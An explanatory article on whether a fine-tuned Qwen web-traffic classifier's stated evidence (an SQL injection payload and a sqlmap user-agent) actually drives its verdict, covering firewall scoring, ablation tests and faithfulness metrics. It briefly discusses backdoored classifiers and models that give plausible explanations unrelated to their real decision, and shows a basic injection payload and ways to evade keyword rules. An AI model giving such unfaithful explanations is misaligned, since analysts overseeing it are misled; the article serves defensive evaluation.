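# Testing whether a language model's stated evidence in a security alert drives its verdict

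## The alert, the verdict and the evidence the model names

Some security tools pass web traffic to a language model, a program trained to continue text, and ask it to label each request malicious or benign and explain the label. The label is the model's *verdict*, and the parts of the request that the explanation cites as reasons are its *stated evidence*. The stated evidence may have produced the verdict, but the model could also have reacted to one familiar string and then written an explanation that cites several sensible signals. The explanation would look the same in either case. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it identifies what actually led to the output, and they have developed experiments to check for this.

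*Qwen2.5-3B HTTP Security Classifier* (Gachara, 2024) is a model card, the page developers publish to describe a model. It documents a version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small, freely downloadable model from Alibaba, that was further trained on labelled web requests. The card's sample request contains the query `id=1' OR '1'='1` and a user-agent header that reads `sqlmap/1.0`. The model's sample answer gives the label "malicious", a confidence score of 0.80, the attack type SQL injection and a three-sentence analysis. The first two sentences concern the query, and the last identifies the user-agent as a known injection tool, "further confirming malicious intent".

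The word "further" implies that two pieces of evidence each added something to the case, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model used both.

### What the request contains

HTTP is the protocol that browsers and other programs use to request pages from web servers. A request has a method (GET requests data from the server), an address, and a set of headers that describe the request and its sender. The address can end in a query string, which passes values such as a record number to the application. Gachara's code gives the model five fields, and only the status code comes from the server's reply.

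| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning | Cited in the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | `GET` | Fetch a page | No |
| URL | `/admin/config.php` | The page requested | No |
| Status | `200` | The server handled the request successfully | No |
| Query | `id=1' OR '1'='1` | A value for the application | Yes |
| User-agent | `sqlmap/1.0` | The sender's name for its own software | Yes |

The query is an attack because of how careless applications talk to their databases. SQL is the language of database commands, and an application that pastes text from a request straight into a command lets the sender write part of that command. Hunt, in *everything you wanted to know about sql*, gives a one-line example, in which code takes an ID from the query string and appends it to a command that selects records. Suppose the application behind the sample request does the same and puts quotation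 marks around the value. The ordinary value `1` produces this command:

`SELECT * FROM settings WHERE id = '1'`

The value in the sample produces this one:

`SELECT * FROM settings WHERE id = '1' OR '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after the first 1 closes the string early, and the database reads what follows as SQL. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns the whole table instead of one record. IEEE's *Sql Injection* gives the example of a login form, where the same fragment gets an attacker past authentication. Security staff call the part of a request that carries the attack the *payload*.

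The model's analysis gets most of this right, but its description of the payload as "boolean-based blind" is doubtful. In a blind attack, the sender cannot see the database's output and has to infer it, typically by sending two requests, one with a true condition and one with a false one, and comparing the pages returned. Hunt describes comparing "or 1=1" with "and 1=2". A single request cannot show that anyone is making such a comparison. The status code of 200 doesn't show that the injection worked either, since a server may return an ordinary page when an attack fails.

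The user-agent is weaker evidence than it looks. MDN's *User-Agent* defines it as a string that lets servers identify the requesting application, its version and its operating system. sqlmap is a free program that automates the search for SQL injection flaws. Attackers have used it, including in the 2015 breach of the telecoms company TalkTalk, but so do testers hired by a site's owner. The sender also chooses the string, so an attacker can run sqlmap under a browser's name, and anyone can put "sqlmap" in a harmless request. IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for the protocol, discourages software from using another program's name but acknowledges that some software does so anyway.

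Verdicts like the one in the sample typically go to a security operations centre (SOC), the unit that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Its monitoring software raises alerts, and its analysts *triage* them by deciding whether each one reflects a real problem, then closing it or passing it on. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes one tier of staff for triage, a second for investigating incidents and a third for hunting threats that no alert has caught. It cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day, of which analysts ignore 62%. Many alerts have an innocent cause, such as a vulnerability scan that the organisation scheduled. If the sample request came from the company's own testers, it would be a real injection attempt but not an incident, and the sqlmap header would be a reason to check the testing calendar before raising an alarm.

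### How a model writes a verdict and a reason

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates both its verdict and its explanation this way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues on this ground that a model's account of itself is unlikely to be real introspection, because the model has no access to information about how it reached its prediction. This is a reason for doubt but not proof, because the same internal computation could contribute to both the verdict and the explanation.

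In Gachara's format, the model writes the label before the analysis, so the analysis cannot have influenced the label. By the time the model mentions the user-agent, the word "malicious" is already part of its input and can influence every later word. The analysis can still be accurate if the model detected both signals while reading the request and used the same information again when explaining. Other classifiers reverse the order. *DeepQ*, a web-attack classifier built on a still smaller Qwen model, writes several steps of reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning can influence the verdict but doesn't necessarily do so.

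The confidence score of 0.80 in the sample answer is text that the model wrote after the label, like the rest of the answer. The *label probability* is instead the probability that the model gave to "malicious" when it had to produce a label. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes the standard way to read it. The prompt ends with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", and each permitted label is a single token. The experimenter takes the model's log-probabilities for those tokens and rescales them so that the probabilities sum to one. In Gachara's format, the natural place to read the label probability is straight after "Classification:".

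The confidence a model states in writing tends to be coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B, a larger and later relative of the card's model, to classify film-review sentences and state its confidence. It used eight different values over the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers gave exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly. The probabilities of the label token did not cluster in this way. Stated confidence can therefore fail to show that a signal matters, because deleting the user-agent might noticeably lower the label probability while the model still writes 95%.

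Written confidence and label probability also carry partly different information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activity just after it answered accounted for 38% of the variation in written confidence over and above what the answer's token probabilities could explain. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree about which number better indicates whether an answer is right, and shows that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical. In the experiments of Merdjanovska and colleagues, written confidence was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.661 against 0.623, where 0.5 is chance). These comparisons concern accuracy, but for finding out what drives the verdict, the label probability is the more direct measure because the software draws the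 verdict from it.

Probabilities are hard to compare near 0 and 1, so experimenters often convert them to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A label probability of 0.80 means odds of four to one, which gives log-odds of about 1.39. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. A signal that multiplies the odds by four adds 1.39 whether it raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.94 or from 0.99 to 0.9975, although the second change looks negligible in percentage points.

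Counting a model's labels over many runs is a poor substitute for reading the label probability. Gachara's code sets the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 0.1, and this multiplies the log-odds between two labels by ten. A label probability of 0.80 means odds of four to one, which become 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. The model would then write "malicious" practically every time. Some commercial services do not return token probabilities, as Merdjanovska and colleagues point out, but anyone who runs a downloadable model like Gachara's can read them directly.

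### Correct, plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a verdict can be good in three ways. It is *correct* if it is true of the attack, meaning that the request does contain an injection that works as described. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. It is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the model's verdict. Herrewijnen and colleagues explain how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. A model can report its actual reasons for a wrong verdict, and it can also give a convincing explanation that leaves out the factors that mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's dependence on accidental patterns in its data.

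Suppose a classifier labels a request malicious whenever the address contains "config" and ignores everything else. When an administrator opens `/config.php?id=7` for routine maintenance, the classifier flags the request.

- If the classifier writes "malicious because the address contains 'config'", the explanation is faithful. It is incorrect, since there is no attack, and few analysts would find it persuasive.
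- If it writes "the sender is probing a configuration file for exposed database passwords, a common first step in an intrusion", the explanation is plausible, but it is false about the request and false about the classifier.
- Now give the same classifier the request from Gachara's card, and let it write only "the first quotation mark closes the string literal". That is correct. It had no bearing on the verdict, and a reader who does not know SQL may not see why it matters.

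The last case depends on the reader, and Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise evaluations of plausibility for ignoring this. A specialist may spot flawed reasoning in an explanation that convinces a layperson with technical-sounding phrases such as "Boolean-based blind".

Gachara's sample answer is largely correct and plausible to most readers, but its faithfulness is unknown. The admin page may have influenced the verdict even though the analysis omits it, and the header may have had no influence even though the analysis mentions sqlmap.

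If the verdict depends on the payload, the model should still catch the attack when the sender changes the user-agent to that of an ordinary browser. If it depends on the word "sqlmap", the sender can evade the model by editing that one header, and every authorised test with the tool will set off an alarm. The model could have written the same three-sentence explanation in either case, so an analyst who believes it may well be wrong to expect the model to catch the attack after the header changes.

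### What analysts do with explanations

People also have trouble explaining their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six alarms from their own production systems. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes, and none of them used AI. They had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and justify the decision in their own words.

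Of the 72 decisions, 60 (83%) were right, but only 22 (31%) were right and had a correct justification. Another 35 right decisions had a justification that was wrong or too vague, and three had none. (The paper's abstract gives 39% for correct explanations, which matches 22 out of the 57 right decisions that had an explanation.) The gap between right decisions and correct justifications was widest for an alarm that software developers had triggered with permitted traffic. Eleven analysts correctly called it false, but only one could explain why. All 12 recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan, and eight explained it with the help of a database that identified the scanner.

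Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition, experience or rules of thumb guided many of the right decisions, though they allow that some analysts knew the reason but explained it badly. Part of the gap surely comes from the task. Guessing gets a true-or-false question right half the time, but a free-text justification can be wrong in many ways, and the reviewers rejected answers such as "this is suspicious" as useless to a colleague. The sample is also small, and the researchers do not generalise beyond this one centre. The 31% measures correctness, because they compared justifications with the actual cause of the alarm. An analyst who honestly reported a hunch would have scored nothing, even though the explanation was faithful.

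Even so, the study is relevant to how much protection a human reviewer provides. These analysts often reached the right verdict without being able to state its cause, and such reviewers seem poorly equipped to notice when a model misstates the cause. Confidence did not reliably indicate a good explanation, since some of the most confident analysts explained their decisions badly.

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 about what they want from an AI system's explanations. Some of the interviewees also judged explanations written by a language model. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Most wanted short explanations. One said that quickly seeing why the system had flagged something, such as a known malicious domain, "boosts my confidence considerably". Another wanted "some context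 about how that percentage was generated", which a written figure such as 0.80 does not provide.

These are statements of attitude from volunteers, some of whom the researchers recruited through other volunteers, and analysts may act differently on a busy night shift. But readers judge relevance and apparent evidence from the text, and Gachara's sample answer has both. It quotes a string and names a tool, and an analyst can confirm within seconds that each appears in the request. That check shows that the stated evidence exists, but not whether the verdict would have changed without it.

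## Why one worked example fits several decision rules

The request on Gachara's model card contains an injection and names an attack tool, and the model labels it malicious. To predict the model's verdicts on other requests, an analyst needs to know its *decision rule*, which is how its verdict depends on what a request contains. Many rules would give a malicious verdict on this request.

Decision rules differ in how many *signals* they use and in how they treat each signal. A signal is one separable piece of the input, such as the payload or the user-agent header. A model may take account of what a string does in the request, or it may react to the string wherever it appears, which is *keyword matching*. A model can combine several signals while only matching each one as a string, so combining signals does not show that it understands them.

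### Combining signals without understanding them

A very simple detection rule uses one signal without interpreting it. Elastic's monitoring software has a rule called *Web Application Suspicious Activity* that raises an alert when the user-agent is exactly `sqlmap/1.3.11#stable (http://sqlmap.org)`. It would miss the request on Gachara's card, whose user-agent gives a different version number. Elastic lists several innocent sources of matching requests, including courses that teach sqlmap. A program could also interpret a single signal, for example by inserting the query value into the application's SQL command and checking whether the command's structure changes.

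The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of detection rules for web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach an application and can block them. It combines many signals with almost no interpretation. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that each matching rule adds points to the request's total: 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. Once all the request rules have run, the firewall blocks the request if the total has reached a threshold, which is 5 by default.

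The user-agent on Gachara's card would earn points. The CRS keeps the names of scanners and attack tools in a text file, and a rule searches the user-agent header for any name in that file. Debian's copy, *scanners-user-agents.data*, lists `sqlmap` on its own line. The rule matches names without checking what the client does, as shown by a log in *913100 Detecting but not Blocking* (David, 2021), a post to the project's mailing list. David had added `aiohttp`, the name of a general-purpose Python library, to the file, and the firewall then reported a client built on that library as a "User-Agent associated with security scanner" and rated the match critical.

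The firewall also gives points to injections. OWASP CRS (2023) shows a request with the value `1 OR 1=1--` matching three rules on the project's public test server, for a total of 15 points. Two of those rules run only at a stricter setting than the default, so a default installation would give the request 5 points. The third rule uses libinjection, a library that splits a value into SQL tokens and compares their sequence with known attacks. This goes somewhat beyond keyword matching, but the firewall still has no information about what the application will do with the value.

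The three matching rules all react to the same query value, so they count as one signal. In OWASP CRS's *Using the CRS Sandbox*, the string `/etc/passwd` scores 10 points, 5 from a rule about access to system files and 5 from a rule about Unix commands. A request with an injection and a sqlmap header, however, would get points for two separate things, and in that sense the CRS combines several pieces of evidence.

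Firewall rules match text patterns regardless of what the text means. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* describes a blogger who submits the heading "Welcome To My Blog" in ordinary HTML tags. At the stricter setting, the tags match a rule for script attacks, although the blogging software handles them safely. A user whose password is `/bin/bash`, the path of a Unix program, would set off an alert at every login. Fortinet, which sells a firewall with similar signatures, warns that the keywords "select" and "user" can make the sentence "please select a user from the group to test our new product" look like SQL injection.

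*Multi-signal reasoning* requires more than a sum of this kind. The verdict has to depend on two or more signals, and the model has to interpret each one in context. An analyst reasons this way when they see the sqlmap header, recognise the injection and then check whether the company has hired testers.

### Five rules and four requests

Two versions of the query and two versions of the user-agent combine to make four requests. The table shows how five simple rules would label them. The weighted sum gives 5 points for the attack string and 3 for the tool's name, and flags any request that scores at least 5.

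| Query | User-agent | Payload string only | User-agent string only | Either one | Both required | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `id=1' OR '1'='1` | `sqlmap/1.0` | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious (8) |
| `id=1' OR '1'='1` | Browser | Malicious | Benign | Malicious | Benign | Malicious (5) |
| `id=1` | `sqlmap/1.0` | Benign | Malicious | Malicious | Benign | Benign (3) |
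| `id=1` | Browser | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign (0) |

Gachara's example has the same query and user-agent as the top row, where all five rules agree. The rules also agree on the bottom row. They differ only on the two mixed requests, and the card does not include a result for either.

In this table, the weighted sum produces the same labels as the payload-only rule. Other weights would make it match a different column, but it would always match one of them. Suppose the payload adds *a* points and the user-agent adds *b* points, with both numbers positive, so that the four requests score *a* + *b*, *a*, *b* and 0. Three cases cover every positive threshold that flags anything:

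- If the threshold is no higher than the smaller weight, either signal is enough to reach it.
- If it is above the smaller weight but not above the larger, the heavier signal decides the label alone.
- If it is above both weights but not above their sum, the request needs both signals.

Therefore, scores can show that a system adds up two yes-or-no signals, but labels cannot. In the table, adding the sqlmap header to an injection raises its score from 5 to 8 without changing its label. For a language model, the corresponding score is the log-odds of the label "malicious".

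The CRS can produce three of these columns under different settings. At the default level, the injection from the test server scores 5 and a sqlmap header scores another 5. With the default threshold of 5, either signal is enough to block a request. Raising the threshold to 10 makes both necessary. At the stricter level, the same injection scores 15, so with a threshold of 10 the injection alone determines whether the request is blocked. OWASP CRS advises against a threshold above 5 because many attacks would get through. Someone who saw only that the firewall had blocked a request with both signals could not tell which configuration was running.

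Each rule in the table could rely on either the meaning of its signals or their exact wording. A model that detects how the quotation mark closes the SQL string would give each of the four requests the same label as a model that has memorised `' OR '1'='1`. Running the four requests through a model can show which signals affect its verdict, but testing whether it relies on meaning or wording requires requests that express the same attack differently.

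### The likelihood ratio of the example

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Bayes' rule says how to use it:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Each of the five rules labels Gachara's request malicious with probability 1. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, so the example doesn't change their relative odds. Someone who thought the payload-only rule twice as likely as the both-required rule before reading the card should still think so afterwards. Ten more requests that combine an injection with a sqlmap header wouldn't change the odds either.

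A verdict on a mixed request is far more informative. Suppose someone assigns each of the five rules a 20% probability, then learns that the model flags the injection when it comes from a browser. This rules out the user-agent-only and both-required rules and raises the probability of each of the other three to one third.

Language models are less rigid than these rules, so the ratio for a real example may not be exactly 1. If a model that mainly used the payload would flag the request with probability 0.99, and one that mainly used the header would flag it with probability 0.95, the ratio would be about 1.04, which is still almost no evidence. The example does count against rules that would miss the request, such as Elastic's exact match or a classifier that calls everything benign, but those were not serious candidates.

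The written confidence of 0.80 doesn't help either, because the card shows only one score. Measuring a signal's contribution requires comparing that score with the score of a request that lacks the signal.

### Why the explanation does not break the tie

The model also wrote that the user-agent further confirmed malicious intent. This statement favours the rules that use both signals only if a model whose verdict ignored the user-agent header would have been less likely to write it. The way developers train such models gives little reason to expect that.

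In *fine-tuning*, a developer shows a model many inputs with the desired answers and adjusts its parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. If the answers contain written analyses, the model learns to produce analyses as well as labels. Suppose every training answer about a sqlmap request described sqlmap as a known injection tool. The model could learn to write that phrase whenever "sqlmap" appears in the header, but choose the label from the payload alone. Both patterns would improve its fit to the training data, and fine-tuning does not require the label and the phrase to depend on the same signal.

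Gachara does not describe the analyses in the training data, so it is unclear whether this happened. The base model probably knew what sqlmap was before Gachara trained it further. The fixed fields of the sample answer do suggest a learned template. *DeepQ* also has a template, which organizes its reasoning under numbered headings such as "Structure Analysis" and "Anomaly Detection". Such a template gives every answer a place for evidence, whether or not the evidence affected the label.

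Training experiments confirm that a model can give correct outputs with explanations that don't match them. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to explain a piece of code and then make a short structured claim about it, with an added training objective meant to tie the explanation to the claim. The models wrote fluent prose and correct claims, but the prose described unrelated algorithms. A version built on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than Gachara's, failed in the same way. Anyone who read the code could see the mismatch, but a reader of a security alert would see nothing wrong when the stock phrase about sqlmap was true, as it usually would be.

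Adding explanations to the training data doesn't reliably improve the decisions either. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports fine-tuning an image-capable Qwen2.5 model to detect implied harm, once on labels alone and once on labels with written rationales. The rationales lowered the detection score on three datasets, in one case from 74.2 to 38.3 out of 100, and raised it on a fourth from 60.4 to 61.9. The experiment did not test whether the explanations were faithful, but it shows that a model can learn from examples of reasoning without acquiring a better decision rule.

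*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) distinguishes whether the text an explanation cites is in the input, whether that text supports the label, and whether it caused the decision. The study tested classifiers with *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker inserts through the training data to force a chosen label. Checking the explanation against the input often exposed the attack, because the model wrote a summary that did not fit its forced label. Determining whether the cited text had caused the decision remained an open problem, and the study calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates". *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) takes a similar view of models that explain human choices.

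Some developers design the system to produce the verdict and the stated evidence separately. The detector in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) first produces a verdict on industrial network traffic. A second prompt then gives the same model the traffic and the fixed verdict, and asks for short strings from the input that support the verdict. The strings must be exact copies, so they will look well grounded whatever drove the verdict. The designers therefore measure faithfulness by changing the classifier's input.

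When a CRS rule matches, it typically logs its identification number and the data that caused the match, so the log lists the actual contributions to the score. OWASP CRS (2026) notes that the final score in version 3 did not show which levels of strictness had contributed to it, and that version 4 records a separate score for each level. A firewall can thus give a faithful account of its verdict without understanding the attack, because the account is a record of the calculation. A language model's explanation is not a record of its calculation, even when what it says about SQL is correct.

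### How authors choose examples

Authors naturally publish examples that work, which weakens an example even as evidence of a model's general quality. Suppose one model answers 90% of requests convincingly and another answers 20% convincingly. A convincing answer to a randomly chosen request favours the better model by 4.5 to 1. But if each author reads ten answers and publishes the best, the weaker model has an 89% chance of producing at least one convincing answer (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1. There is no sign that Gachara searched for a flattering answer, and a clear, familiar case is a sensible way to show how to use a model, though a poor way to find out how the model decides.

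This case is very familiar. The fragment `' OR '1'='1` appears in introductions to SQL injection, and *DeepQ*'s demonstration also uses a quotation mark in a parameter called `id`. Prisma Cloud, a security product with a web firewall, gives customers a handful of commands for checking their installation. One sends the value `' OR '1` in a parameter called `id`, and another sets the user-agent to `sqlmap`.

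Prisma Cloud's commands send those signals in separate requests. The injection request is labelled `curl`, after the program that sends it, and the request labelled `sqlmap` has no query. A customer who runs both learns whether the firewall reacts to each signal alone. Gachara's example combines the signals. Each is a well-known sign of attack, so almost any rule a model might have learned would flag the combination.

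### What the card's figures show

According to the *Qwen2.5-3B HTTP Security Classifier* card, Gachara trained the model on 2,000 requests from six months of production traffic, half benign and half malicious. The card lists a share for each attack type, with SQL injection at 5.4%. The listed shares add up to 99.1%, so they must be shares of the 1,000 malicious requests rather than of all 2,000. The training data therefore included about 54 examples of SQL injection.

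Gachara does not report how many of those 54 named an attack tool. If nearly all did and no benign request did, a rule based on the header would fit these examples as well as one based on the payload, and training would not favor the payload rule, which a security expert would want. Another 14% of the malicious requests were reconnaissance, in which someone probes a site for weaknesses. If some of those came from scanners that sent ordinary queries, the model could have learned from them to flag a tool's name by itself. The model could learn any of the five rules, depending on the mix of signals in the training data, and the published percentages do not show that mix.

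In testing, the model labelled 28 of 30 requests correctly, including 13 of 15 malicious ones and all 15 benign ones. Such small numbers leave a lot of uncertainty. A *Wilson interval* collects the true success rates *p* that are reasonably compatible with an observed share *s* of *n* cases. At the 95% level, these are the rates for which

|*s* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

| Test requests | Correct | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
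|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 of 30 | 93% | 79% to 98% |
| Malicious | 13 of 15 | 87% | 62% to 96% |
| Benign | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80% to 100% |

Even if the model raises no false alarms on the benign test requests, it could still raise them on up to a fifth of such traffic. The intervals also assume that the test cases are a random sample of the requests the model will face, but a suite of 30 may well be hand-picked. The card lists 11 attack types, so 15 malicious cases amount to one or two per type.

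A larger test would narrow the intervals but might not show which rule the model uses. If every injection in a test of 10,000 requests came from sqlmap and every benign request came from a browser, all five rules would score 100%. Accuracy helps distinguish the rules only when the test includes requests on which they disagree. Even then, if there are few such requests, the overall percentage can hide how the model handled them.

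Good results on familiar data can also come from surface patterns. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect malicious prompts. The classifiers failed on unfamiliar data because they had learned superficial features of the text. Yet when asked directly, three language models, including a 14-billion-parameter relative of Gachara's, judged malicious and benign prompts with high accuracy, so the classifiers built on them were not using knowledge the models had. A fine-tuned classifier could have the same problem, so evidence that Qwen understands SQL would not establish that Gachara's version relies on that understanding.

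Research on software vulnerabilities shows that an accuracy figure can include many correct verdicts with wrong reasoning. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, asked ten models, none newer than 2025, whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability and what caused it. They used 114 known vulnerabilities, each in its original and its repaired form. The reasoning was wrong in 30.3% of the correct verdicts. This figure measures whether the stated reasoning was correct, not whether it drove the verdict. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and described the line that caused the flaw as good practice. A developer who followed that report would probably have repaired the wrong line.

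Newer models explain more flaws correctly, but they still have trouble with the repaired versions. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) tested four current models on 200 vulnerable functions and their patched versions. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, identified an exploitable statement and explained it acceptably in 73% of the vulnerable functions, but it classified both functions correctly in only 42% of the pairs. Depending on the model, 23% to 61% of the patched functions also received a confirmed warning. Pinzger and colleagues count every such warning as an error, although some may point to other real flaws. A reader who saw only a vulnerable function, with its correct label and sound explanation, would not know that the model might say much the same about the repaired code.

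### What a single case can refute

One case can disprove a claim about all cases. For example, the claim that the model flags every request whose user-agent names sqlmap is false if the model gives a benign verdict to even one harmless request with that header.

Testing the claim that the model always uses the user-agent requires a pair of requests, such as the same injection sent once with `sqlmap/1.0` in the header and once with a browser's name. If the label probability is identical in both, the claim is false. Comparing only the labels could miss the header's effect, because the header might raise the score of a request that the model would have flagged anyway.

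Such a result refutes only the claim about every request. Under the either-one rule, changing the header doesn't change the verdict on a request that contains an injection, but the verdict depends on the header when the query is harmless. An analyst who concluded from the pair that the model ignores user-agents could still get a false alarm when a hired tester opens an ordinary page with sqlmap.

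## Removing the cited evidence, or keeping nothing else

An explanation that cites an injection and a sqlmap header implies that the model would have been less likely to answer "malicious" without them. An experimenter can check this with an *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising part of the model's input and measuring what changes. One test removes the cited evidence and leaves the rest of the request alone, while the opposite test keeps only the cited evidence.

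The usual formulas come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text collections in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. *ERASER* adapted both tests from earlier work. Let *x* be the original request, *r* the cited evidence and *x*∖*r* the request without it. Let *p* be the probability of the label that the model gave to the original request.

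comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*∖*r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r*)

If the cited evidence drove the verdict, comprehensiveness should be large, because removing that evidence should lower the probability the model assigns to the verdict. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because the cited evidence alone should produce nearly the same probability as the full alert. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means the evidence is closer to sufficient. A negative comprehensiveness means that the probability of the verdict rose when the cited evidence was removed.

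### The two tests on the sample request

The explanation on Gachara's model card cites the query and the user-agent. The table shows one way to edit the request for each test.

| Field | Original | Cited evidence removed | Only cited evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | `GET` | `GET` | `GET` |
| URL | `/admin/config.php` | `/admin/config.php` | `/index.php` |
| Status | `200` | `200` | `200` |
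| Query | `id=1' OR '1'='1` | `id=1` | `id=1' OR '1'='1` |
| User-agent | `sqlmap/1.0` | Browser | `sqlmap/1.0` |

The method and status already have their most ordinary values, so only the URL needs to be replaced with a neutral one in the last column. The experimenter reads the label probability for each version.

Suppose the probability of "malicious" is 0.98 for the original alert, 0.30 without the cited evidence and 0.95 with only the cited evidence. Comprehensiveness is then 0.68 and sufficiency is 0.03, which looks like a good result for the explanation. On the log-odds scale, the drops are 4.74 and 0.95. The second drop is not negligible, since the odds fall from 49 to 1 to 19 to 1. The admin page, which the explanation never mentions, was therefore contributing to the "malicious" verdict.

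The two tests are most useful together, because each combination of results has a different reading.

| Cited evidence removed | Only cited evidence kept | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Little change | The cited evidence carried the verdict |
| Little change | Little change | The cited evidence was enough, but so was something else |
| Large fall | Large fall | The verdict needed both cited and uncited evidence |
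| Little change | Large fall | Uncited evidence carried the verdict |

These readings assume that the model gives a benign verdict when nothing in the request is unusual. If it answers "malicious" even to an ordinary browser request for `/index.php`, no edit will change the verdict, and keeping only the cited evidence will seem to preserve a verdict that the model would have given without it. The experimenter should therefore also test a fully neutral request.

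*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation *incomplete* if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites a factor that did not. The two tests are good at exposing incomplete explanations but can miss unsound ones. If the injection alone determined the verdict, removing the injection and the sqlmap header together would still cause a large fall, and keeping both would still preserve the verdict. The claim about sqlmap would appear to be supported, even though the injection caused the whole effect. In the extreme case, an explanation could cite the whole request. Its sufficiency would be zero, a perfect score, because keeping the cited evidence would mean keeping everything. Comparisons between explanations therefore have to control for how much text each one cites, and checking the claim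 about sqlmap requires removing the header separately.

Luo and colleagues also use the keep-only edit as a repair. A helper model deletes everything that the explanation does not credit, and the original model answers again from what is left. In multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, this brought explanations much closer to the measured influences, largely because the uncredited hint had been deleted. The repair changes the answer to fit the explanation, which makes sense if the omitted factor was improper, such as a job candidate's gender. It is riskier for security alerts. Analysts tend to want short explanations, so a model may leave out a relevant detail that it used. Deleting that detail could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

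### What to put in the gap

"Removing" the user-agent can mean several different edits, and each one has its own drawback.

| Replacement for `sqlmap/1.0` | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Delete the whole line | The prompt has four fields, and the model probably learned from prompts with five |
| Leave the field blank | Some scripts send no user-agent, so a blank may itself look suspicious |
| Insert a marker such as `[REMOVED]` | The model may never have seen such a value in this field |
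| Insert one browser's string | A browser's name is evidence of an ordinary visitor, not an absence of evidence |
| Insert many strings from real traffic and average the results | This takes more runs and a suitable log |

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to sample a replacement from real data. The experimenter can draw it independently of the rest of the input, or from examples that share the features still present. The second method can mislead when the input is a web request. Requests that contain an SQL injection often come from attack tools, so a user-agent drawn from similar requests may well be another tool's name. Replacing one suspicious header with another would then make the header seem hardly to matter, even if the model relied on it.

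The choice of replacement can change the result considerably. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed the same randomly chosen words from sentences in five ways and measured how often two older text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, still gave the right label. On film reviews, replacing words with a string of zeros left BERT up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate than replacing them with a special mask token. Cutting words out left RoBERTa up to 4.72 points behind the best method. Hase and colleagues recommend the mask token or a setting that makes the model ignore the missing words. The mask token does not carry over easily to Gachara's classifier, because BERT first learned language by filling in masked words and Qwen learned by predicting the next word.

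An edited input may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Hase and colleagues point out that the model then cannot have learned from its training data what to answer. Its answer, and any score calculated from it, depends partly on accidents such as the random initial values of its parameters. They reduced the problem by training classifiers on extra copies of the data with random words removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on the edited text by up to 22.9 points. It also lowered comprehensiveness scores by as much as 24 points, which suggests that odd inputs had inflated the scores of the ordinary classifiers. A developer could train a security classifier this way from the start, but an auditor cannot apply the method to a finished classifier, because retraining would produce a different model.

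*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a gentler alternative to abruptly deleting tokens. It blanks out a random fraction of each token's internal representation, according to how important an explanation rates that token. This requires access to the model's internals and a numerical importance score for every token. A written explanation like the one on the card doesn't include those scores.

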